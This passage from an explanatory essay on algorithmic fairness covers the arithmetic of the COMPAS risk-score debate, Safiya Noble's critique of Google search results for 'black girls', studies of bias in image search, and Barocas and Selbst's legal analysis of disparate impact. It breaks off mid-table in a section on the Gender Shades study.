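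(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different reoffending rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
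|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Others rated higher risk (40% of all such ratings) | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 217/500 = 43% | 173/600 = 29% |

The score treats the two groups identically by Northpointe's measure, yet people in group A who never reoffend are one and a half times as likely to get a higher-risk rating as those in the other group who never reoffend. The groups' reoffending rates resemble those in Broward County, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's count.

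A designer can choose which measure to give up. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward to that for white defendants, while keeping the PPVs equal, would raise the share of Black defendants who reoffended but were missed by the score from 28% to about 70%. Alternatively, the designer can equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 35% in both groups above, a higher-risk rating would be correct 68% of the time in group A and 59% in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, and finds that even small differences in PPV allow the error rates to be much closer. But one way to equalise the error rates is to set a different cutoff for each race, which is clearly disparate treatment.

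Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and so on for every score.
- Balance among people who reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance among people who do not reoffend: their average score is also the same in both groups.

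The three can hold together only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Say that people who don't reoffend have an average score of x in both groups, and people who do have an average of y. Calibration makes each group's overall average equal to its reoffending rate, so for groups with rates of 50% and 40%,

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

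The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by instinct.

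### Attempts to soften the conflict

These results establish that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the total for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

Imbalance is the gap in average scores between people of different groups with the same outcome. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The last term compares the group's share of the people who reoffended with its share of those who did not. Among Broward's Black and white defendants, Black people made up 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, a difference of about 0.12. With a mean squared error of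 0.2, the total would be about 0.023, and halving the error would halve the total.

A developer who makes a score fairer by one measure without making it more accurate has therefore only moved the unfairness to another measure. The totals are weighted sums in which imbalances against the two groups can cancel out, so a total of zero would not guarantee that everybody was treated fairly. Greater accuracy would help, but reoffending has proved hard to predict.

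*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPVs can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's identity still holds, so unless the rule makes no false positives, the groups must end up reoffending at the same rate. That seems unlikely with COMPAS, because defendants can hardly respond to a formula they have never seen.

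Removing race from the data does not easily solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when the groups' outcome rates differ, deleting every trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also deletes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

### A mistake in ProPublica's data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) found an error in ProPublica's figures, which researchers had used for three years. ProPublica meant to drop anyone it had followed for less than two years, but it applied this rule only to people who had not reoffended. It kept 998 reoffenders who should also have been dropped, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%.

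| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others.

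The correction weakens Northpointe's reply more. The gap in PPV grows from 4 points to 6, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But it runs in the opposite direction from the disparity ProPublica criticized, because higher-risk ratings were correct more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe had used the same data in its rebuttal and also missed the error.

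### Which measure matters

The mathematics does not settle which side is right. The case for comparing error rates begins with defendants who would not reoffend. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk. Chouldechova shows that the average racial difference in punishment among these defendants equals the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's rates, this is 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or on average about two and a half months more for Black defendants. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates, which remained among defendants with similar numbers of earlier offences.

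The argument for calibration is based on how judges interpret scores. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 45% risk for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

False positive rates can also change without any change in how people are scored. In group A above, 217 of the 500 people who did not reoffend had a higher-risk rating. If the police arrested another 250 people from this group for trivial offences, and all of them scored low and never reoffended, the false positive rate would drop from 43% to 29%, but the original 217 would be no better off.

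Calibration also misses some kinds of unfairness. Suppose two neighbourhoods have reoffending rates of 50% and 40%, and the rate within each is the same for Black and white residents. A score that ignored people's records and gave everyone their neighbourhood's average would be perfectly calibrated for both races. It would also be careless, and if more Black defendants lived in the first neighbourhood, they would suffer most of the harm.

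The choice between measures of fairness depends partly on what happens after a high score. If it leads to jail, a false positive can keep an innocent person locked up for months. But a false negative may be worse for the defendant if a high score brings drug treatment or help finding work. The federal courts designed their own risk tool for supervising people after conviction, when a high score can bring such help.

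### Age and the secret formula

ProPublica also compared the scores themselves, rather than their error rates. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences, the current charge and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Rudin and colleagues object that this model handled age badly. They plotted COMPAS scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age followed a curve, though Northpointe's documents describe a straight line. After removing their estimate of the age effect, they tried to predict the rest of the score from criminal records, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.520 to 0.506 points in their best model. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

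Their criticism is partly misdirected, because they say ProPublica's model assumes a straight-line effect of age, but its published results use three age bands. The bands are wide, however, and Black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so age could still explain some of the 45%. There can also be a consistent difference between groups even when average error improves only slightly.

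Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compared Black defendants with otherwise similar people, using three methods designed to separate cause from correlation, and estimated that being Black raised the score by 12% to 19%. These methods can adjust only for what is in the data, and the public records leave out the COMPAS answers about work, education and drug use. Neither team could therefore tell whether those answers explain the remaining gap. Northpointe could resolve the question by publishing its formula.

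Rudin and colleagues make their strongest point with a fully transparent rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In Broward, this rule's false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS are roughly twice as large. Anyone who considers unequal error rates proof of bias must therefore also call the age rule biased, or explain why age is different.

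Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. He noticed the wrong entry only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he could not show how the error had affected his score. The Houston teachers faced a similar problem with their ratings. Errors can also favour a defendant. One man in the Broward data had 40 earlier charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but received the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues suspect that someone left out or mistyped his record, but they can't be sure without the formula.

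### Arrests as a measure of crime

All these calculations treat a new arrest as a new crime. Police miss many offenders and sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the measures of fairness can be misleading.

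Suppose 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants commit another crime, and the police arrest 85% of the Black offenders but only 65% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates will be 51% and 39%, the same as in ProPublica's data, even though the true rates are equal. About a third of the white defendants with no new arrest will have reoffended, compared with fewer than a fifth of the Black defendants. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to that of white defendants.

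Nobody knows the real rates of offending. The gap between arrests and behaviour is probably widest for drug crime, as Lum and Isaac's Oakland study suggests, and sending patrols where past arrests were made can widen it. Police solve violent crimes more often, so arrests for violence may be a better guide. Yet the COMPAS violence score had a similar pattern of errors to the general score, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones. Only 20% of the people it rated higher risk were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

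Flawed arrest data also complicate the common objection that fairness rules reduce accuracy and so free people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. This is right in principle, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they had no better record of crime than anyone else. They adjusted a model so that it rated equal shares of each group high risk, then checked it against ProPublica's follow-up data. The adjustment had a drawback, since the number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk, by their own definition of a false positive, rose from 107 to 250.

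They also report that a standard model trained on the Broward data widened the racial gap already in them, and infer that COMPAS does the same. But Northpointe did not build COMPAS from those data, which describe people COMPAS had already scored. The result is a reason for caution about models that copy existing scores, but it does not measure what COMPAS does.

### Whether courts should use the score

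COMPAS separates people by risk. ProPublica found that defendants with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as those with low scores. But COMPAS is much less impressive as a yes-or-no prediction. In Barenstein's corrected data, the higher-risk and low-risk ratings were right for 66% of defendants, while assuming that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 64%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS. Northpointe, by then called equivant, objected that the experiment had misdescribed its model and lacked an independent sample to test the results.

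Defenders of risk scores compare them with judges. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools predict better than professionals, and warns against abandoning the tools because of bad headlines. Rudin and colleagues agree that a judge's reasoning can be as hidden and inconsistent as any formula. But they cite several studies, some using the Broward data, in which rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as more complicated models. These rules are short enough for a judge to memorise and a defendant to check.

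A court that wants a risk score therefore has little reason to buy a secret one. Publishing the rule would have let Rodríguez show how the wrong entry had affected his score. But doing so would not eliminate the gap in false positives, because a rule based on age and past crimes produces error rates about as unequal as those of COMPAS.

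## Noble's Algorithms of Oppression and the search for "black girls"

A page of search results can shape how people see a whole group. Safiya Noble spent twelve years in marketing and advertising before becoming a professor. In 2009 a friend told her to search Google for "black girls" and see what came up. In *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of her book, Noble (2018) recalls that she was stunned but assumed the result was an aberration. She tried the search again when her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins were visiting, looking for things they could do. The page was full of pornography, and she closed the laptop before the girls could see it.

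In the book, Noble dates that second search to autumn 2010 in one place and spring 2011 in another. The best evidence is a page she saved on 18 September 2011. In *Google Search*, Noble (2013) counts half of the first ten results as pornographic or sexualised. Three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls, and one was for Black Girls, a British rock band of white men. The ads beside the results were all sexual too, including some that claimed to be for dating. Noble later wrote in Time that she had not typed "porn" or "sex", yet the text on the page included "porn star", "hardcore" and "teen". She had used Google's default settings, according to *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, a University of Illinois News Bureau interview prompted by Sweeney's study of arrest ads.

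Noble described the problem in Bitch, a feminist magazine, in spring 2012. By that August, pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned it. In The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*, she wrote that the new top result was a non-pornographic site that played on stereotypes of Black women. She links the change to Panda, an update to Google's ranking software, but Google first released Panda in February 2011, seven months before she saved her page of results. A later version may have made the difference, or Google may have responded to the criticism, but Noble says outsiders can't know.

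The magazine article was a popular version of her doctoral research in library and information science, *Searching for black girls* (Noble, 2012), which she completed in December 2012. The book followed in 2018. One passage implies that pornographic titles were still on the first page of search results in 2014, but they closely match the wording she recorded in 2011, so the date is probably a mistake.

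### Trust, advertising and rank

In October 2013 a United Nations campaign printed Google's search suggestions over the mouths of women in photographs. The suggestions for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign treated them as evidence of what people believe. Noble objects that this puts all the blame on users and none on the company that turns their searches into suggestions.

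Noble's argument starts from how much people trust search engines. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of users said that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy, and about two-thirds of frequent users considered search engines fair and unbiased. Noble also cites a Pew finding that 62% of users did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. She argues that people therefore use Google much as they would a public library, although it is an advertising company.

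When they were graduate students, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." They made the prediction in an appendix to the paper that introduced Google.

Noble then turns to how Google ranks pages. Brin and Page's method, PageRank, treats a link to a page as a vote for it, much as scholars judge an article by how often others cite it. A vote counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high rank and few other links. In the original formula, with its usual setting,

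rank of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ (rank of each page linking to it / number of links on that page)

A page that nobody links to has a rank of 0.15. Suppose two blogs that nobody links to each contain a single link, to a magazine for Black girls. The magazine's rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15), or about 0.4. If the owner of a porn site sets up 40 pages that link only to that site, the site's rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × 40 × 0.15, or 5.25. This is thirteen times the magazine's rank, even though no reader has shown any interest in the site.

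Google has worked to defeat such tricks, and by 2013 it used more than 200 factors to sort pages. But the large search engine optimisation industry helps websites rise in the rankings, and businesses with money can buy more of that help than community groups can. Noble also points out that scholars review an article before others cite it, while nobody checks a web page before linking to it.

Ranking pages by clicks raises a different problem for minorities. Suppose 1,000 people search for "black girls" and 300 of them want pornography. The other 700 want things such as books, clubs or hair advice, but no more than 100 want any one thing. Ranking by clicks would put pornography first, although 70% of the people searching did not want it. Noble similarly argues that even if every Black girl searched for herself, people looking for pornography would still outnumber them.

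Noble concludes that groups with little power can't control how a search engine represents them. A bad result also harms them more, because strangers tend to judge a member of such a group by the group's reputation.

### Old stereotypes in a new medium

Noble describes her approach as Black feminist, meaning that she examines race and gender together and begins with questions a Black woman would have reason to ask. Research on racism often takes Black men as the typical case, and research on sexism often takes white women, so both can miss problems particular to Black women. For example, Google's results for "women" and for "black people" might each look acceptable while those for "black girls" did not.

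Noble uses critical discourse analysis, a method she takes from the linguist Norman Fairclough. She describes the words and layout of the results page, interprets them by following the links, and explains them by their social history. An important part of that history is the "Jezebel" stereotype of Black women as sexually insatiable. Slave owners used it to excuse rape when the law treated enslaved women as property and did not recognise them as victims. The word "girls" adds to the harm because it presents adult women as children and makes searches about children return sexual content.

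Noble's training as a librarian led her to compare Google with library catalogues, which have also presented prejudice as neutral classification. Earlier scholars had shown that the Library of Congress Subject Headings and the Dewey Decimal System misrepresented women, Black people, Asian Americans, Jews and Roma. Noble cites the campaign to replace the subject heading "illegal aliens". The Library of Congress agreed to drop the term in 2016, but members of Congress objected, and the change took until 2021. The campaigners knew which institution chose the words and could see the whole list, whereas people who object to a search ranking can see only its results.

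### Content, clicks or money

A porn site could reach the top of the results because the web contained many such pages with many links, because users clicked on them, or because somebody paid. Noble discusses all three explanations, often in the same sentence, but her evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Possible cause | Evidence that fits | Evidence that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pages and links on the web | By a 2006 estimate, the web had 420 million pages of pornography on 4.2 million sites | A count of the pages and links that mentioned "black girls" |
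| Users' clicks | By the same estimate, people made 68 million searches a day for pornography | Records of what people clicked after this search |
| Payments by advertisers | All the ads beside the results were sexual | Any sign that paying Google raised a site's unpaid ranking |

The ads show that sellers of sex were willing to pay to appear beside "black girls" and that Google accepted their money, but they don't explain the ten unpaid results. Noble writes that the advertising system influences these too, and that Google's clients pay for places on the first page either directly or through a "gray market" in optimisation. But a site that hires an optimisation firm pays the firm, not Google, and Noble describes such firms as often working against Google. She also cites a 2010 report by Consumer Watchdog, which found that Google placed its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above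 competitors'. This is evidence that commercial interests can affect rankings, but Google had no such stake in the porn sites.

The content of the web is a more likely explanation for several of her other examples. In 2016 an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mostly pictures of Black women, while "professional hairstyles" returned pictures of white women. Leigh Alexander pointed out in the Guardian that many of the pictures of Black women came from pages protesting against the idea that their hair was unprofessional. Google's software had matched the words to the pictures without accounting for the protest.

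Similarly, a search for "Jew" used to return antisemitic sites. If antisemites used the singular noun more than other writers did, a program that matched words would favour their pages. Google advised people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. Noble replies that this advice makes the searcher responsible for a result that only Google can change.

The improvement in the search results in 2012 is some of the best evidence for Noble's view that Google shares responsibility for them. The results changed that summer even though pornography was still on the web and people were presumably still looking for it. If Google changed its software, as seems likely, it could have done so earlier. It had also removed neo-Nazi sites from its results in France and Germany, where the law required it. So even if other people's pages and clicks produced the original ranking, Google's decision not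 to change it was also a cause.

Noble argues that the cause matters less than the result, because a search that does not mention pornography should not return it. She compares her position to that of a radio listener, who can object to racist lyrics without knowing how a transmitter works. This is a good reply to the claim that only engineers may criticise Google, and it is enough to justify asking Google to fix its results. But it does not support her stronger claim, which she calls the core of her argument, that Google biases its results for its own profit. Testing that claim about causes would require Google's records.

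### Dylann Roof's searches

The most serious harm the book discusses involves Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who murdered nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In a statement attributed to him, Roof wrote that the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, had led him to search for "black on White crime", and that he had found the website of the Council of Conservative Citizens. The group presented itself as a conservative news source, but it had grown out of organisations that fought school desegregation in the 1950s and 1960s.

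Noble repeated the search in Los Angeles on 3 August 2015 and in Madison, Wisconsin, on 5 August. She signed out of her accounts, and another researcher checked the results on a different computer. The top result was a site that promoted hatred of Black people, followed by several other conservative and white nationalist sites. Noble (2018) writes in *Algorithms of Oppression* that the results included no work by historians or other experts on race, and did not lead to the FBI's crime figures, which show that other white Americans commit most violence against white Americans.

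Noble ran her searches in August 2015, weeks after the murders and more than two years after the events that had prompted Roof's search. By then, news coverage of Roof's statement could already have changed the results, which may differ from what he saw. Noble does not claim that Google caused the killings, and writes that "a straight line cannot be drawn between search results and murder."

The phrase probably influenced the results. White supremacists use "black on white crime" far more than criminologists do, so their pages match it best. A more neutral search, such as "homicide by race of victim", would be more likely to lead to official statistics, but a person who has just absorbed the racist phrase has no reason to choose the neutral one. Noble's argument is strongest here, because a librarian who heard Roof's question could have told him that it rested on a false assumption, while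 the search engine gave him a ranked list without that warning.

Some sites also hide who runs them. In Howard's (2018) interview, *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, Noble discussed martinlutherking.org, which looked like an educational site about the civil rights leader but belonged to Stormfront, a white nationalist forum. A high ranking makes such a site look more credible, even to visitors with no racist intentions.

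### Selected searches and changing results

Noble did not sample searches systematically, and she says she uses "only a handful of illustrative searches". Examples can prove that a problem exists without showing how common it is. If a researcher checked 10,000 searches about groups of people and 1% returned something degrading, that would still be 100 examples, more than enough for a book, and the book would look much the same if the true figure were 50%.

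In 2011 Noble saved results for "white girls", "African American girls", "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and several other phrases. She writes that women and girls in general fared badly and that Black girls fared far worse than the rest, but she leaves a detailed study of the other searches to future work. Comparing counts for each phrase on the same day would have shown how large the racial gap was. If "African American girls" had returned little pornography, for example, the problem would have had more to do with the phrase "black girls" than with searches for the group under any name.

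In June 2016, Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, searched Google Images for "three black teenagers" and got police mug shots. When he changed "black" to "white", he got cheerful stock photographs. His video of the two searches spread widely within 48 hours. Google described the results as an anomaly outside its control. Soon afterwards, the search for white teenagers also returned a picture of a white suspect, and more wholesome pictures of Black teenagers appeared. Ali changed only one word, as a researcher would in an audit study, but he tested only one pair of phrases.

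The book also treats very different systems as examples of one problem. Besides rankings, it covers search suggestions, a photo app that labelled Black people as "apes", and a Google Maps search in which a racist slur led to the White House while Barack Obama was president. Noble replies that Google calls each of these a glitch and fixes it after a public complaint, but new ones keep appearing. The repetition suggests that Google was not testing its products well enough for this kind of failure, though it does not show that the failures share a technical cause.

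Search results also change quickly, so readers can't easily check Noble's examples. Shortly before the book came out, the IEEE, an association of engineers, criticised it because a search suggested on its cover did not produce what the blurb described. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the association, later apologised and admitted he had not read the book. Noble had written that her results came from 2009 to 2015 and that readers should treat them as history. Since she had saved dated copies of the pages, different results in 2018 were no evidence against her.

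### Google's advertising keywords

In July 2020 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that Google's Keyword Planner still connected "Black girls" with pornography, eight years after Google's search results had improved. Keyword Planner suggests search terms to advertisers. The Markup (2020) entered "Black girls" and received 435 suggestions. Google's own filter classed 203 of them, or 47%, as "adult ideas", and many of the rest were also sexual.

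Most of the suggestions for "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were also pornographic. Business of Tech (2020) noted that most of the suggestions for boys of the same ethnic groups were too. This does not fit an explanation based only on the treatment of women. "White girls" and "white boys" returned no suggestions.

The lists for the white terms were probably empty because Google had already blocked suggestions for them and had not done the same for the others. It is hard to believe that nobody searched for pornography using the words "white girls". If Google did block suggestions selectively, the bias lay in whom it had protected, and public demand for pornography would not explain it. The Markup could not see inside the system, so this remains an inference.

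After the reporters asked about it, Google blocked suggestions for every combination of "boys" or "girls" with a racial or ethnic term, according to The Root's *Google's Online Marketing Tool Identified 'Black Girls' Searches With Porn*. That removed the pornography, but it also meant that a charity or publisher trying to reach Black girls got no suggestions. The investigation supports Noble's complaint that Google repairs individual products after bad publicity. It supports her theory of profit less well, because Google gave up the whole list as soon as reporters asked.

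### Systematic studies of image search

Researchers have since addressed the sampling problem by choosing searches in advance and comparing the results with an outside standard. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in Google's image results for 45 occupations with US employment figures. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of actual chief executives. The two figures were within five percentage points of each other for nearly half of the occupations. Overall, the pictures slightly exaggerated existing stereotypes and showed somewhat too few women.

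Metaxa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *An Image of Society*, using figures for 2020 and adding race. Women made up about 42% of the people pictured in an occupation that was half female, and people of colour made up about 16% in one where they were 22% of workers. The gender gap had hardly narrowed in five years.

These gaps are much smaller than the one Noble's page might suggest, but the studies counted who appeared in image searches for jobs, which are fairly ordinary searches, and did not measure how often a search for a group returned pornography. Employment figures are also a debatable standard. A user who wants an accurate picture of the workforce would want 27% of the chief executives shown to be women, while one who wants to encourage girls might prefer half.

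The 2015 study also tested whether the pictures affect what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation before and after seeing search results that the researchers had manipulated. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so someone who first estimated 30% and then saw pictures that were 70% female would move to about 33%. One page of results has a small effect, but people see many such pages over the years. Participants also rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype, so a search engine that learned from users' satisfaction could strengthen the stereotype.

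*Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024) was a much larger study, with over a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb for 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender stereotypes were stronger in the images than in text from the same sites. In an experiment, people who searched Google for pictures of occupations afterward held more stereotyped beliefs than people who searched for written descriptions.

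The order of results can influence people too. Noble cites a 2013 experiment by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson in which manipulated rankings shifted voters' preferences between candidates, and 75% of the participants did not notice the manipulation. This experiment and the image experiments support her assumption that search results affect beliefs, which her own method could not test. None of them measured how a Black girl is affected when she searches for herself and finds pornography.

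In October 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan extended the evidence to AI-written text in *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models*. They found that online images and videos showed women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no such difference in the workforce. When they asked ChatGPT to write résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced, and when asked to rate applicants, it favoured older men. A chatbot may reproduce the same distortion in a single document with no visible source, whereas a search engine's list lets a reader compare ten sources. But writing a résumé is a different task from answering a question about a group, so the study does not establish how chatbots would handle Noble's searches.

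### Public search

Noble doubts that technology companies will solve the problem by training more Black programmers. In 2016 Black Girls Code, an organisation that teaches programming to Black girls, was due to move into Google's New York offices as part of a $150 million diversity effort. She supports such teaching but objects to making girls responsible for fixing products that adults built, especially when companies overlook qualified Black graduates. She wants engineers to study the history of racism and work with people trained in the humanities and social sciences. A more diverse staff might well have noticed the results for "black girls" sooner, though she does not test this.

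The law offers groups little help against degrading search results. Since 2014, people in the European Union have been able to ask search engines to remove certain links about them, but this right belongs to individuals, so no one can use it to remove results about Black girls as a group. In the United States, free speech protections make a claim over such results even harder to win. The discrimination laws that apply to job and housing ads don't cover the results Noble describes either, because no one was refused a job or a home through them.

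Noble proposes regulating Google, breaking it up and publicly funding alternative search engines. These would work with librarians and public-interest journalists, and would have no advertisers to please. She also imagines replacing the ranked list with a display that colours content by type, such as red for pornography and green for business. Users could see everything available and choose a colour without coming across pornography by accident.

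Noble's proposal to colour-code search results by category would solve the problem she started with, but someone would have to decide what counts as pornography, and a sex education page or a work of art might be labelled as such. Her own history of library catalogues also weakens the case for publicly owned search engines. The Library of Congress sells no ads, yet its subject headings were prejudiced for decades, and politicians delayed the removal of the heading "illegal aliens". A public search engine would still have to rank pages from the same web, and a government could press its operators to favour the government's views.

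Public funding would have a clearer advantage if the search engine also published its ranking rules and totals of what people clicked. Researchers could then find out whether links, clicks or payments had put a porn site first. Since 2022, a European research project, OpenWebSearch.eu, has been building a shared index of the web that different organisations can use to run their own search engines. A shared index would make it cheaper to start a competitor to Google, and with several engines ranking results differently, users could notice when one was badly wrong.

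## How these works shaped the fairness critique

By the time Noble's book came out in 2018, lawyers and computer scientists had spent several years turning separate findings about ads, scores and search results into a field of study. One of the texts they started from was a law article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, in which Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked whether US law can deal with software that discriminates when nobody intends it to.

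### Five ways a model can discriminate

Barocas and Selbst explained their argument to the EEOC in July 2015. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), they consider an employer who wants software to pick out good applicants by learning from the records of past employees. Bias can enter in five ways:

1. The target variable is whatever the software tries to predict. "Good employee" is too vague to compute, so the employer must choose something measurable, such as sales or length of service. Each choice favours different applicants.
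2. The training data are the past examples. If managers used to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, the software can learn to reject them too. If the firm employed few older people, the software has little evidence of what a successful older employee looks like.
3. The features are the facts the employer records about each person. An employer that knows where applicants studied, but not what they can do, will overlook capable people from groups that seldom attend well-known universities.
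4. Some features are proxies. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It left distance out because of its likely link with race.
5. Masking is the deliberate use of data to hide prejudice. Barocas and Selbst worried about it least, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that an employer would gain little from the effort.

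The list also fits the earlier cases. If biased clicks caused the gap in arrest ads, the problem lay in the training data. Facebook's "ethnic affinity" was a proxy, and the dispute over judging teachers by test scores is partly about the target variable.

### Accurate models and faulty ones

Barocas and Selbst argue that Title VII's test of whether a practice is job-related works badly for software, for reasons that depend on whether the model is accurate.

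An accurate model can exclude a group because the trait it predicts actually differs between groups. If people with long commutes quit sooner, and more of them are Black, the employer can show that distance predicts how soon employees quit, which is a legitimate concern. A court would probably accept this justification.

A model's fault may be invisible, which makes it harder to challenge. Suppose supervisors rate women five points lower than men for the same work. A model trained on those ratings will predict lower ratings for women. The predictions will look accurate when the employer checks them against the next year's ratings, because those ratings have the same bias.

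Many employers buy their hiring software. The law can hold an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, but it is hard to argue that an employer refused to fix a program it can't alter. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a very strict test of necessity would reliably catch faulty models, and that this test would almost end the use of data mining in hiring. They didn't want that, because careful use of data could also reduce discrimination.

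*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply in the same journal, is slightly more hopeful. It is written as a ruling by the supreme court of the imaginary state of Zootopia. The ruling requires an employer to show that its model predicts good work and to explain why it does. An employer could not rely on an accurate proxy that nobody understood, but could still rely on commuting distance, because it is obvious why long commutes make people quit.

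Barocas and Selbst concluded that the problem requires "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness.'" Lawyers disagree about what discrimination law is for. Some think it should stop anyone from sorting people by race or sex (anticlassification), and others think it should end the lower standing of some groups (antisubordination). Setting a separate risk-score cutoff for each race violates anticlassification but might serve antisubordination.

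### The workshops and the government reports

Barocas also helped build the field's institutions. In 2014 he and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Chouldechova presented her work on COMPAS at the 2016 meeting. The workshops led to a conference, which first met in New York in February 2018 and is now called FAccT. Sweeney gave a keynote there, and the AdFisher team published their legal analysis of Google's job ads in the proceedings.

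Some of this influence is documented. Barocas and Selbst cited Sweeney's study in their testimony to argue that an employer could hardly justify rejecting someone because an arrest ad appeared beside their name, if a criminal record was irrelevant to the job. O'Neil recommended their draft on her blog, mathbabe, in October 2014, almost two years before her book came out. In that post, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, she agreed with them that existing laws were not equipped for the problem.

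The US government took up the early cases quickly. A May 2014 White House report on big data described Sweeney's findings and noted that she could not determine their cause. It recommended that the EEOC and other agencies acquire more technical expertise, and Barocas and Selbst repeated that recommendation to the EEOC a year later. The FTC's 2016 report grew out of the workshop where Sweeney had presented her later work.

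In other cases, influence is only plausible. In a second report, in May 2016, the White House warned about poorly chosen data, unrepresentative samples and records of past prejudice. These warnings resemble Barocas and Selbst's list, but statisticians had known about such problems for decades. In its 2023 guidance, the EEOC told employers that they could be responsible for tools they bought from others. This addressed one of the gaps Barocas and Selbst had described, but the agency might well have reached the same position without them.

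### Gender Shades

Most early studies looked at one trait at a time, comparing Black and white names, for example, or male and female users. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared two traits at once in *Gender Shades*, which they presented at the 2018 conference. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph.

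Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They labelled each by sex and by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists developed, and then counted each program's mistakes. Microsoft's error rates were:

| Skin | Women | Men | Both sexes |
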